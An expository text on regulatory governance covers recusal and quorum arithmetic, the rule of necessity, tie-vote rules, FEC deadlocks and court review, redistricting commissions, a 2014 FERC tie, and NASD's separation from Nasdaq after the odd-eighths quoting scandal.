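P(quorum lost) = Σ C(9, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 5 to *k* = 9

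Here *k* is the number of conflicted members and C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of nine. At *p* = 0.2, the chance of five or more conflicts is about 2 percent. It rises to 10 percent at *p* = 0.3, 27 percent at *p* = 0.4 and 50 percent at *p* = 0.5. Doubling the frequency of conflicts from 0.2 to 0.4 makes a lost quorum about 14 times as likely.

Vacancies make the problem worse. If one seat is empty and the quorum remains five, four conflicts are enough to stop the board, which has about a 6 percent chance of happening at *p* = 0.2. With two empty seats, the chance is about 15 percent. An appointing official can therefore make recusals much more disruptive by leaving seats empty, without changing the recusal rules.

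These figures depend on the assumption that conflicts are independent. That is plausible when a board decides one company's licence application and each member has ties to a different company. It fails when a decision affects the whole industry, because every member who works in the industry then has a conflict.

Suppose one decision in five affects the whole industry, so all nine members have a conflict, and nobody has a conflict in the other four. Each member still has a conflict 20 percent of the time, but the board now loses its quorum on 20 percent of decisions instead of 2 percent, and the blocked decisions are the ones that set rules for everyone.

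The safest way to keep recusals from costing a board its quorum is to limit the number of industry seats. A board with *n* members and a quorum of *q* can lose up to *n* − *q* members and still act, so a board of nine with a quorum of five can lose four. If three members work in the industry and all three withdraw, six remain, and the board keeps its quorum even if one of them is ill. If five members work in the industry, only four remain, and the board can't make any industry-wide decision unless someone waives the conflict.

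### The rule of necessity

The rule of necessity allows an official with a conflict of interest to decide a matter when nobody else has the authority to decide it. The rule comes from the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. In 1430 an English court allowed the chancellor of Oxford University to judge a case in which he was a party, because there was no provision for appointing another judge.

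The leading American case is *United States v. Will* (1980). Federal judges had sued over laws that stopped their scheduled pay rises in four consecutive years. Every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices, had a financial interest in the outcome. The Court held that the statute on disqualifying judges had not replaced the rule of necessity, because otherwise the plaintiffs would have had no court to hear their case. It then ruled for the judges on two of the four years and against them on the other two.

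Others could examine the justices' mixed ruling and published reasons, though the ruling does not show that the justices ignored their own interests. A regulator's board that relies on the rule of necessity should likewise disclose each member's conflict and explain its decision, because the rule makes a conflicted vote lawful but does not make it less biased.

The rule of necessity also works poorly for a board on which only some members have conflicts. If five of nine members work for regulated firms and the other four are too few for a quorum, letting all five return would give them control of the decision. Under a narrower rule from California's political ethics regulator, a state or local board may bring back only as many disqualified members as it needs, and it chooses them by lot or another impartial method. The nine-member board would bring back one industry member. If a majority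 of those present decides, that member's vote would change the outcome only if the other four split evenly.

Courts do not always accept that a conflicted board must decide a case. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's optometry board, made up entirely of optometrists in private practice, planned to hear charges against optometrists employed by a company. Board members could have gained business if those optometrists lost their licences, and the Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that this financial interest disqualified them. Section 208 has no express exception for necessity, so a federal official with a conflict should look for a waiver or an exemption before relying on the common-law rule.

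### Finding someone else to decide

A legislature can avoid relying on the rule of necessity by providing for substitute members. In 1925 all three justices of the Texas Supreme Court withdrew from a case because they belonged to the Woodmen of the World, a fraternal society with an interest in the disputed property. So many male lawyers and judges were members that the governor appointed three women to hear the case. The women, none of whom had belonged to the society, ruled in its favor.

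Replacing recused members with substitutes preserves the quorum, but whoever picks the substitutes could pick people who will vote a certain way. Appointing a pool of substitutes before any dispute arises and drawing from it by lot is safer. Substitutes must pass the same conflict test as regular members and have enough preparation to understand a technical decision. In a small industry, a pool of current practitioners might have the same conflicts as the regular members.

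A decision can also go to a higher authority. Reserve Banks approve many routine applications from banks, but the Federal Reserve Board handles those from institutions with ties to a Reserve Bank director. The Board reviewed Goldman's 2008 application for that reason. This arrangement is simple if the higher authority has the staff and independence to do the work.

Delegation to staff can keep routine work moving. In February 2017, just before FERC fell to two commissioners, one short of its quorum, it authorised staff to take certain actions on rate filings and other routine matters. Staff could not approve major contested projects, which had to wait until new commissioners restored the quorum in August. FERC lost its quorum through vacancies rather than recusals, but a board facing mass recusal could prepare in the same way.

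Delegation has legal limits. At the end of 2007 the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, expected to fall from four members to two. It delegated its powers to a group of three members. One soon left, and the remaining two decided almost 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 that the two members lacked the authority to decide them. A statute should therefore specify what staff or a smaller panel may decide when the board cannot act. It should also protect the staff's jobs and pay from conflicted members, as the Fed does by keeping class A directors out of decisions about senior supervisors.

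The last option is to base the quorum on eligible members only. The SEC normally needs three of its five commissioners, but its rules allow two to act if recusals leave only two eligible. Unlike a general cut in the quorum, this does not let two commissioners make decisions at an ordinary meeting while their colleagues are away.

A quorum that counts only eligible members can still leave a major decision to very few people. If five members of a nine-member board withdraw and the quorum is a majority of the remaining four, three members can meet and two can pass a rule. A legislature could set a minimum, such as three votes in favour, and send the matter to substitutes or a higher authority if fewer than three members are eligible. Without substitutes or a higher authority, a conflict that affects the whole board leaves nobody to decide.

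## Evenly divided boards and rules for breaking ties

A board's vote can also tie even when every member is present and eligible. Most legislatures reduce this risk by giving a board an odd number of members. Election regulators are a common exception because they oversee parties and candidates, and a party with a majority of the seats could investigate its rivals and excuse its own conduct. Dividing the seats equally between the parties prevents this by giving each a veto, but it makes ties more likely.

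The effect of a tie depends on the default outcome. If a board must vote to open an investigation, a tie protects the accused. If a company's new price takes effect unless the board objects, a tie lets the company charge it.

### How often an even board ties

Suppose six members vote independently, and each is as likely to vote yes as no. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of votes, and 20 of them put three members on each side. The chance of a tie is:

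C(6, 3) / 2⁶ = 20/64 ≈ 31 percent

Ties are rarer when members tend to agree. If each member votes yes 80 percent of the time, the chance of a tie falls to about 8 percent.

If party discipline makes each of two three-member blocs vote as a unit, the board ties whenever the blocs disagree. A single member who crosses over turns a 3–3 tie into a 4–2 majority, so the number of ties depends heavily on how free members are to leave their bloc.

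Empty seats make decisions harder when the law requires a fixed number of votes. Suppose a board needs four votes to decide either way, and each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. The board would fail to reach a decision 31 percent of the time with six members voting, 62.5 percent with five, and 87.5 percent with four.

### The Federal Election Commission's four-vote rule

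The US Congress created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, to enforce campaign finance law. The president appoints its six commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. At least four must agree before the FEC can take enforcement action, make a rule or issue an advisory opinion (a formal answer to a question about what the law allows) (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). Democrats and Republicans have usually held equal numbers of seats, so most decisions need support from both parties.

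FEC commissioners don't have to hold party office, but many have worked as congressional staff, political professionals or election lawyers. Unlike Brian Kemp in Georgia, none of them is running for election, but congressional leaders, whose campaigns the FEC regulates, reportedly help choose commissioners by suggesting nominees to the president.

When someone files a complaint, the commissioners first vote on whether there is reason to believe a violation occurred. Four yes votes open an investigation. A tie prevents one, and the commission then normally votes to close the file.

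### Measured deadlock rates

Estimates of how often the FEC deadlocks vary widely, partly because people count different things:

| Period | Measure | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Closed enforcement cases with at least one deadlocked vote | 4.2% | Ravel |
| July 2008 to June 2009 | Enforcement cases with a deadlock | about 13% | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2008 to June 2009 | Advisory opinions with a deadlock | about 17% | Congressional Research Service |
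| 2016 | Closed enforcement cases with at least one deadlocked vote | 37.5% | Ravel |
| April 2019 to April 2023 | Closed enforcement cases with at least one split vote | 46.7% | Cooksey and colleagues |
| April 2019 to April 2023 | Closed enforcement cases with a split on every vote except closing the file | 10.3% | Cooksey and colleagues |

The figures for 2006 and 2016 come from Ravel (2017), a Democratic commissioner who thought the FEC had become dysfunctional. The Congressional Research Service (2009) studied the first year of a reconstituted commission and found that it deadlocked on a minority of its votes. The most recent figures come from *Supplemental Responses*, in which three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, answered questions from a House of Representatives committee.

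The committee had asked only about cases the commissioners discussed in private meetings (executive sessions). Of those 451 cases, 289 (64 percent) had at least one split vote. Cooksey and colleagues objected that only cases with some initial disagreement reach an executive session. Adding the 168 cases that the commissioners settled without one lowers the rate to 46.7 percent. An earlier response by two other Republican commissioners, Petersen and Hunter, shows a similar drop. Over eight years, 50.6 percent of the cases in executive session had a split vote, compared with 32.1 percent of all closed cases.

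Cooksey and colleagues also argued that one split vote doesn't mean the case deadlocked. A commissioner may propose a motion she expects to lose, to put her preferred outcome on record, before the commissioners agree on something else. That is a good reason to give more weight to the 64 cases in which every vote split except the one to close the file. They make up 14 percent of the cases in executive session and 10.3 percent of the larger group.

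Even under a narrow definition, people can differ on which votes are ties. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), Bradley Smith, a Republican former chairman of the FEC, counted 3–2 and 3–1 votes as deadlocks, since vacancies and recusals can leave the larger side short of the four votes needed for a decision. Cooksey and colleagues did not count a motion that four commissioners had voted against, because four votes against are also enough to decide it.

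These rates don't weight cases by importance, so a tie over a late financial report counts as much as one over millions of dollars in illegal spending. Ravel wrote that in nearly every major case of the preceding years, the commission had either deadlocked on whether to investigate or failed to hold violators fully accountable. If she was right, there could be a serious problem even with a low overall rate, but her claim depends on who decides which cases are major.

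The trend is also disputed. According to the Investigative Reporting Workshop, nine Republican former commissioners told Congress that deadlocks had not become more common and that the complaints came from "regulatory activists who haven't gotten their way". Ravel's comparison of two years, ten years apart, does show a large rise on one measure, but it cannot show when or why the rise happened.

### Court review after a tie

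Congress gave people who file complaints a way to challenge a deadlock. They can sue if the FEC dismisses their complaint or fails to act on it. If a court finds the dismissal contrary to law, it can order the FEC to correct it. If the FEC does not comply, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly.

A court reviewing an agency's decision normally examines the agency's reasons, but a tied commission has no agreed reasons. The D.C. Circuit instead reviews the statement of the commissioners who voted against proceeding. Lawyers call them the controlling commissioners, although they may be only three of six.

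The same court, the D.C. Circuit, later allowed these commissioners to avoid much of the review. Agencies have broad discretion over which cases to pursue, and courts generally do not second-guess it. In *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC*, Judge Neomi Rao, joined by three colleagues, wrote that courts cannot review a dismissal based on this discretion. Three commissioners can therefore block an investigation and, by citing limited staff or a backlog, may also prevent a court from examining their view of the law.

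The reason commissioners give for dismissing a complaint can determine whether a court may review the dismissal. In 2018 End Citizens United, a political action committee, filed two complaints against the campaign of Republican senator Rick Scott of Florida and a supporting group, New Republican PAC. The FEC's commissioners split 3–3 in May 2021 on whether to find reason to believe that violations had occurred. The three who voted no justified dismissing the first complaint as a matter of discretion, and the second on legal grounds. In January 2024 an appeals panel held that it could not review the first dismissal, but it reviewed the second and upheld it, according to a case summary by the FEC (2024).

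End Citizens United PAC (2024) asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that Congress had expected deadlocks when it required agreement between the parties, and had provided court review to counter them. On this view, letting three commissioners escape review by mentioning discretion removes Congress's remedy for deadlocks. Judge Rao holds that the separation of powers leaves decisions not to prosecute with the executive branch, even when the vote is split.

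The full court cancelled the panel's judgment in October 2024 and heard the case in February 2025. It had still not ruled in July 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?*, 2026), when the complaints were eight years old. A remedy this slow has little effect on the campaign that prompted the complaint.

Direct suits against alleged violators are possible but rare. The gun safety group Giffords sued the FEC in 2019 for failing to act on its complaints about the National Rifle Association's campaign spending. Giffords won, and the judgment allowed it to sue the association's affiliates directly. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit left that judgment in place, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026).

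### The defence of deadlock

Supporters of the even split see ties as a safeguard. At a 2023 hearing, Democrats on the House committee that oversees elections called for changing the Federal Election Commission's membership, while Republicans defended its gridlock as a feature, according to Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023). The Congressional Research Service lists related arguments, including that Congress designed the commission to require consensus and that some ties reflect honest disagreement over new or complex questions.

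Georgia's 2018 election supports this defence. Kemp probably could not have announced his investigation of the Democratic Party if he had needed a Democratic official's vote. A campaign regulator can damage a candidate just by opening a case, and a court may clear her only after the election.

But the protection is uneven if one side generally wants less enforcement. Former commissioners Trevor Potter, a Republican, and Ravel wrote that Republican commissioners "largely refuse to enforce the law against anybody, Democrat or Republican". If so, those commissioners mainly want less enforcement rather than protection for their own party, and they get it from a tie because the default is to do nothing. The Republicans who deny that deadlock is a problem may sincerely believe that much of campaign finance law restricts free speech, but they still gain more from a tie than commissioners who favour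 enforcement do.

Ties can also change the rules that campaigns follow in practice. Campaign lawyers from both parties told the New York Times that they advised clients to treat a 3–3 split almost as official policy, according to Election Law Blog's *Nick Confessore in the NYT on FEC 3-3 splits*. A client who knows that three commissioners will vote against investigating can predict that the commission will not act.

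A tied vote on an advisory opinion, by contrast, leaves the person who requested it without the legal protection that a favourable opinion gives to someone who relies on it in good faith. Deadlock therefore tends to favour campaigns that are willing to take risks over those that ask permission first.

The deadlock eased in 2024 without any change in the law. One Democrat began voting with the three Republicans to loosen limits on political fundraising and spending, according to AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024). These votes met the four-vote rule's requirement for bipartisan agreement but did not bring the stronger enforcement that critics of deadlock wanted.

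A bill that the House passed in 2019 and 2021 would have cut the commission to five members, with no more than two from one party. The fifth member would have broken ties, as an independent chair does on some boards. The Senate never passed the bill. Opponents feared that a president would choose a nominally independent member who reliably sided with the president's party, making the commission the partisan regulator that the even split is meant to prevent.

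### The FEC without a quorum

Most FEC decisions need the agreement of four commissioners, so the commission cannot make them with fewer than four in office. Garrett counts four periods when it had fewer than four. The first lasted six months in 2008, the second about nine months in 2019 and 2020, and the third about six months in the second half of 2020.

The Federal Election Commission's fourth period without a quorum began on 30 April 2025. A Republican commissioner had resigned that January to work for the vice president. President Trump removed the Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, who said he had no legal power to do so. A second Republican's departure left three members. The last Republican resigned in October, leaving two Democrats.

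The shutdown has much broader effects than a 3–3 vote. Staff can still publish financial reports and accept complaints, but the commission cannot open investigations, impose fines or issue advisory opinions. In the 12 months before the shutdown, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties. It has resolved no enforcement cases by vote since, according to CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026).

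Members of Congress from both parties have asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for help that it could not give. In April 2026 a Republican congresswoman asked whether she could use campaign money for childcare while she voted, and an official told her that the commission could not issue an opinion. In July two members, one from each party, asked for help in keeping AI chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterm elections. One of the two commissioners replied that the FEC "cannot proceed".

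By December the backlog exceeded 300 cases, nearly a third of which were approaching the five-year limit for bringing a case. On 1 December a Senate committee voted along party lines to advance two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). If the Senate confirms them, the commission will have two members from each party and a quorum again. But every major decision will need the votes of all four members, so any one of them will be able to block it.

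The president's power to remove members adds another risk. In June 2026 the Supreme Court gave presidents more freedom to dismiss members of independent agencies. The following month Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, and its last Republican resigned. The commission has four seats, and each party can hold at most two, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026).

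A president could more easily stop the FEC from acting by removing commissioners than gain control of it. If he dismissed every commissioner from the other party, the three from his own would still be one vote short of the four needed to act. He could try to fill another seat with a sympathetic independent, but the Senate would have to confirm the nominee.

### Wisconsin's judges and the commission that replaced them

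Wisconsin tried a regulator whose members could not belong to a political party while they served. The legislature created the Government Accountability Board in 2007, after prosecutors charged legislative leaders of both parties with using state employees for campaign work. It put six retired judges in charge of elections, campaign finance and ethics. A panel of appeals court judges proposed candidates, and the governor chose from them, subject to confirmation by the state Senate.

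The judges needed four of six votes to act, as FEC commissioners do. But they had no party leaders to please and belonged to no party bloc, so their votes were less likely to divide along predictable lines. The election law scholar Daniel Tokaji presented the board as a model for other states.

The board lost the legislature's support after it joined an investigation of Scott Walker, the Republican governor. Prosecutors suspected that his campaign had illegally coordinated with conservative groups during the recall elections of 2011 and 2012. They used a John Doe investigation, in which a judge can forbid witnesses to speak publicly. In July 2015 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ended the investigation, holding that the alleged coordination was not a crime.

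Republican legislators said that the board's staff had pursued conservatives for political reasons and that the judges had failed to control them. They also cited state audits that found the board had failed to carry out some of its duties on time. The board's defenders answered that the Republicans were punishing a watchdog for investigating their allies. The court's ruling gives the critics a reasonable argument that the investigation went too far, but it doesn't establish partisan motives. The legislature could have corrected the administrative failings without abolishing the board.

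Governor Scott Walker signed the law abolishing Wisconsin's Government Accountability Board in December 2015. In mid-2016 two evenly divided commissions took over, one for elections and one for ethics and campaign finance. The Elections Commission has six members. Four legislative leaders, two from each party, pick one member each. The governor appoints two former local election clerks, one from each party's list. A decision still takes four votes, so it now needs support from both parties.

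In December 2019 a judge ordered the new commission to remove about 200,000 voters from the rolls because they might have moved. The commissioners split 3–3 on what to do. The Democratic members wanted to keep these voters registered, and the tie kept them on the rolls while the case was on appeal. Higher courts later ruled that the commission had no duty to remove them.

A failed vote also kept the commission's chief administrator, Meagan Wolfe, in her job. In 2023 all three Republican members voted to reappoint her, while the Democrats, who also wanted her to stay, abstained. A fourth vote would have sent her appointment to the Republican-controlled Senate, which was likely to reject it. In 2025 the state Supreme Court held that she could remain in office because the commission had no duty to appoint a successor. Under a four-vote rule, members can therefore block a decision by abstaining.

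The judges were better placed to act against either party, but the legislature could abolish their board when the majority turned against them. An evenly divided commission may be safer from abolition, since each party would lose a veto by ending it. However, the commission can rarely investigate a politician unless members chosen by the leaders of that politician's party agree.

### Three remedies in redistricting

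Redistricting commissions draw the boundaries of electoral districts, usually every ten years after the census. They cannot keep the old boundaries indefinitely, because courts require districts to have roughly equal populations. If a commission deadlocks, someone else therefore has to decide the boundaries.

California's redistricting commission has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members who belong to neither party. A map needs votes from at least three members of each group, nine in all. Three Democrats, three Republicans or two of the other members can block it. If the commission fails to approve a map, the state Supreme Court appoints experts, called special masters, to draw one.

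Neither party can be sure it would gain from the special masters' map, which gives both a reason to compromise. The commission passed its maps with large majorities in 2011 and unanimously in 2021. Its selection rules, which exclude recent candidates, party officials and lobbyists, probably helped too, as did the state's drawing of the first eight members by lot from a pool of screened applicants. But in November 2025 voters temporarily replaced the commission's congressional map with one favouring Democrats, in response to a new Republican map in Texas.

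Legislative leaders in Arizona choose two Democrats and two Republicans for the state's redistricting commission, and those four pick a chair from outside both parties. If the four split evenly, the chair decides. In 2012 the chair joined the Democrats to pass a map for the state legislature by 3 votes to 2. In December 2021 a different chair joined the Republicans to pass a congressional map by the same margin.

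Giving an independent chair the deciding vote ensures a decision but makes the chair a target for removal. In 2011 Arizona's Republican governor and Senate removed Colleen Mathis, the independent chair of the state's redistricting commission, accusing her of misconduct. The state Supreme Court reinstated her about two weeks later. An independent chair needs more protection from dismissal than the other members do, because replacing the chair can change the result of every close vote.

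New York's commission has ten members. Legislative leaders of the two parties appoint eight, and those eight choose the other two from outside both parties. Approving a map normally takes seven votes. If no map gets seven, the commission sends the legislature the map with the most support.

In January 2022 the members split 5–5 and sent the legislature two rival sets of maps. The legislature, where Democrats had large majorities in both houses, rejected both sets, and drew its own maps when the commission failed to agree on a second attempt. Democratic commissioners had less reason to compromise than their Republican colleagues, because deadlock seemed to favour their party.

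The advantage ended in April 2022, when New York's highest court ruled that the legislature had not followed the constitutional process. A special master then drew new congressional and state Senate maps. The court later ordered the commission to finish its work. In 2024 nine of the ten members agreed on a congressional map, but the legislature rejected it and passed a slightly different one.

A neutral fallback doesn't guarantee agreement. Virginia's redistricting commission, with eight members from each party, deadlocked in 2021 even though it also knew a court would draw the map if it failed. Half of its members were sitting legislators, who had more at stake in the boundaries than the citizens on California's commission did. But the fallback prevented either party from taking control of the map when the talks failed.

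### The 2014 tie over New England's electricity prices

FERC normally has five commissioners, but in September 2014 it had four. They had to decide what to do about an auction run by ISO New England, the region's grid operator. In the auction, power plants offered to be available three years later, and customers would ultimately bear the cost.

Too few plants competed, so the operator's backup pricing rules took effect. The region's capacity costs rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion in one year. Critics blamed the owner of Brayton Point, a large coal plant in Massachusetts, for exercising market power, according to Power Magazine's *Deadlock Strikes the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*.

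Under the Federal Power Act, a new rate takes effect 60 days after a utility files it unless FERC orders otherwise. Two commissioners wanted to examine whether the auction prices were reasonable, and two would have approved them. The 2–2 tie let the prices take effect, so power plants kept the higher payments even though no majority had found them fair. New England's jump ball could not have helped because it applies to changes in market rules, not auction results.

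This default can reasonably be defended, because companies need to know what they will earn, and a regulator with an empty seat could otherwise delay their prices indefinitely. The tie also doesn't show that the prices were unfair. FERC separately investigated one company's bidding and found it justified. But the default meant customers needed three votes to get a hearing on the prices, while the power plants needed only two to prevent one.

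The consumer group Public Citizen and officials from Connecticut asked FERC to reconsider. FERC's secretary replied that there was no order to reconsider. They then went to court, where the *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2015) argued that the lack of a majority was not a decision that judges could review.

In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit held that a tie vote at FERC was not an agency action it could review, because FERC acts only by majority vote. The challengers pointed out that the court does review ties at the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The court answered that the FEC differs from FERC in two ways. Campaign finance law expressly allows suits over the FEC's dismissals and failures to act, and Congress built the FEC in a way that makes regular ties likely.

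The tie left customers with the higher prices. They could still file a complaint under another section of the Act, but their case would have been harder to make because they would have had to prove that the prices were unreasonable.

In 2018, Congress changed the law so that when a tie lets a rate change take effect, opponents can challenge FERC's failure to act in court as if it were an order. Each commissioner must also publish a statement explaining her views, which gives judges some reasons to examine. The new rate still takes effect while the challenge proceeds.

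The new law applied when FERC split 2–2 in October 2021 over a trading platform for utilities in the Southeast. Nineteen utilities and other power suppliers had proposed the platform, and environmental and clean energy groups opposed it. FERC refused to reconsider, saying that the opponents had asked after the deadline. This time the D.C. Circuit could hear their challenge. In *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), it ruled partly in their favour and sent the matter back to FERC, 21 months after the platform agreement had taken effect because of the tied vote.

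## Separating a regulator from the firms that own it

Recusal rules and voting formulas deal with individual members' conflicts. They help less when the organisation itself has the conflict, as an industry association does if its income depends on the firms it disciplines. Replacing an official doesn't solve this, because the new one has the same reason to keep those firms happy.

The usual remedy is structural separation, which moves rule-making and enforcement into a unit with its own board, budget and staff. In the best-known example, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a US self-regulatory organisation, owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded there. A pricing scandal in the 1990s led it to split the two jobs. Its successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), regulates US brokerage firms, and some people have proposed it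 as a model for regulating AI.

### What separation has to move

US law requires securities brokers and dealers to belong to a self-regulatory organisation. Congress chose this system partly because it expected direct federal regulation to cost too much, and partly because it wanted people close to the market to help write and enforce the rules, given how complicated trading was. The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004) describes how member firms can weaken such a regulator by dominating its funding, controlling its board or influencing its staff.

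Changing the board alone is therefore not enough. If the commercial side still sets the regulatory budget, its executives can underfund an investigation without ordering anyone to stop it. If it also decides promotions, an investigator who pursues a large customer may risk her own promotion. In 2003 a single member firm paid about 47 percent of the transaction charges at the National Stock Exchange, a small market that was also responsible for regulating its members.

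An organisation can keep its regulators in-house under a committee of independent directors, move them into a subsidiary, or sell the commercial business. In a subsidiary, the regulatory staff report directly to the parent's board, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *Self-Regulation Revisited*, so the board's membership still matters. Selling the business removes more of the conflict, but the regulators then lose daily contact with the people who run the market.

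### Nasdaq's missing price quotes

In the early 1990s the prices of most Nasdaq stocks moved in eighths of a dollar. Dealers called market makers each posted a price at which they would buy a share and a higher price at which they would sell it. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors. If those prices were $20 and $20.25, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250. With a spread of one eighth, the loss would have been $125.

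In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) studied 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8), which kept the inside spread at 25 cents or more. Trading activity and other likely influences on spreads did not explain the pattern. Christie and Schultz could not rule out implicit collusion, in which dealers keep prices up through an unspoken understanding.

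Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that on 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths much more often, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. A sudden drop in the dealers' costs is unlikely to explain the change. The publicity may not have been the only cause, however, because NASD officials had met dealers on 24 May and urged them to narrow their spreads.

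Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, offered preference trading as an innocent explanation. Brokers often send orders to a favoured dealer who promises to match the best price on the market, whatever her own posted price. A dealer who posts a better price may then win few extra orders, so she has little reason to post one.

Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the New York or American stock exchange. Spreads fell immediately after the move for stocks that dealers had quoted only in even eighths, but not for stocks they had quoted in both odd and even eighths. If the wide spreads had reflected the cost of trading those stocks, they should have stayed wide. The exchanges used a different trading system, but that alone would not explain why only one group's spreads fell.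 Barclay disclosed that he was a consultant to investors who were suing the dealers.

The strongest evidence came from the dealers, through thousands of hours of recorded calls that SEC staff reviewed and traders' testimony under oath. The SEC's *Report Pursuant to Section 21(a)* (1996) concluded that dealers had followed a pricing convention in more than 80 percent of US stocks on Nasdaq's main list. A dealer whose buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart was expected to quote only in even eighths of a dollar. Dealers who broke the convention received complaints by phone, and some competitors refused to trade with them.

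Preference trading suggests a motive for the calls but can't fully explain them. Because dealers promised to match the best price, one dealer's better quote cut everyone's profit. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, but the SEC thought the convention harmed investors with or without one. Dealers later agreed to pay about $1 billion to settle the investors' lawsuits.

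### What NASD knew

NASD's by-laws guaranteed its member firms a majority on its board. Committees made up mainly of people from those firms decided whether to bring disciplinary charges, heard the cases and ruled on applications from new firms. A dealer on a district committee could therefore help decide whether to let a competitor into the market.

The SEC found that by 1990 NASD knew of facts pointing to the convention. In June of that year its trading committee, which consisted largely of dealers, discussed the convention and the phone calls. The committee called the matter "internal" and left it to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive sent top management a memo that described the missing quotes and the pressure on dealers, and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price. NASD still did not investigate. When Christie and Schultz's study appeared, NASD publicly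 denied the problem and sponsored research to discredit the study's finding.

NASD had worried about wide spreads mainly because companies might move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange. This concern came from owning Nasdaq, since a regulator with no stake in it would have had no listings to lose. Selling Nasdaq would have ended this conflict, but NASD's committees might still have protected dealers. Removing that second conflict required changing who sat on the board and the committees.

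NASD's enforcement was also uneven. It made special inspections of brokerages that had annoyed dealers by heavily using an automatic system for small orders. But from 1991 to 1994 it brought only six formal cases against large firms for refusing to trade at their posted prices. In 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned, it brought 13. This increase came before NASD separated its regulators from the market, which suggests that outside pressure can change enforcement without a new structure.

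In NASD's defence, dealers who avoided odd eighths broke no particular NASD rule, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. The SEC faulted NASD mainly for not investigating why they did so. NASD settled in August 1996 without admitting or denying the findings.

### The Rudman Committee and the split

In November 1994, NASD's board appointed a committee under Warren Rudman, a former US senator, to review how the organisation governed itself. According to *Rudman Committee Releases Summary Of Conclusions And Recommendations* (1995), the committee thought NASD had done its job "professionally and reasonably", and it rejected the claim that dealers controlled NASD. Eleven months later, the SEC found that dealers had exerted undue influence. The SEC's finding deserves more weight, because NASD had chosen the Rudman Committee's members and told them not to review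 the matters the SEC was investigating.

The committee concluded that the jobs of running a market and regulating dealers had become confused, and that both had suffered. It recommended two subsidiaries under one parent, NASD Regulation to oversee the dealers and another to run Nasdaq, each with its own board and staff. Members of the public would hold half the seats on each subsidiary's board and a majority on the parent's. Critics wanted NASD to give up Nasdaq completely, but the committee thought this might deprive the market of industry expertise, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

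The proposed board of NASD Regulation had 14 public members, 14 industry members and the unit's chief executive. If everyone was present and the two groups voted against each other, the chief executive would cast the deciding vote. Whoever hired and paid the chief executive would therefore have had considerable influence over close votes.

NASD adopted most of the plan in 1996, with smaller boards. The parent delegated its powers to the subsidiaries but kept final responsibility for them. In its settlement, NASD also agreed to stop letting industry committees decide whether to bring charges. Professional hearing officers would preside over disciplinary cases, but industry members would still make up a majority of each panel. NASD promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years, mostly on surveillance and enforcement.

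A few years after the split, NASD's by-laws still defined non-industry members loosely enough to include outside directors of brokerages. These directors could therefore help make up the majority that was supposed to represent people outside the industry.

Separation also made information more likely to get lost between the two units. Nasdaq paid NASD Regulation more than $138 million to regulate its market in 2002 and 2003. In February 2005 the SEC criticised Nasdaq for failing to pass on what its staff had observed. A separate regulator needs a legal right to the market's data, and the market's staff need a clear duty to report what they see.

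NASD began selling Nasdaq in 2000 and had sold its whole stake by the end of 2006. It is hard to say how much investors gained from the separation. Dealers had started using odd eighths two years before the 1996 split. In January 1997 the SEC began phasing in rules that, among other things, added dealers' prices on private trading systems to Nasdaq's public quotes, according to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003). Before then, dealers could offer better prices on those systems than they gave the public. The new rules targeted the pricing convention directly, so any later fall in spreads may be due more to them than to NASD's new boards.

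### The pay of the New York Stock Exchange's chief

The New York Stock Exchange also regulated its members while running a market for them. In August 2003 it disclosed that its chairman and chief executive, Richard Grasso, would receive $139.5 million in accumulated pay and retirement benefits. The directors who approved his pay over the years included executives of firms that the exchange regulated. Grasso resigned three weeks later at the board's request.

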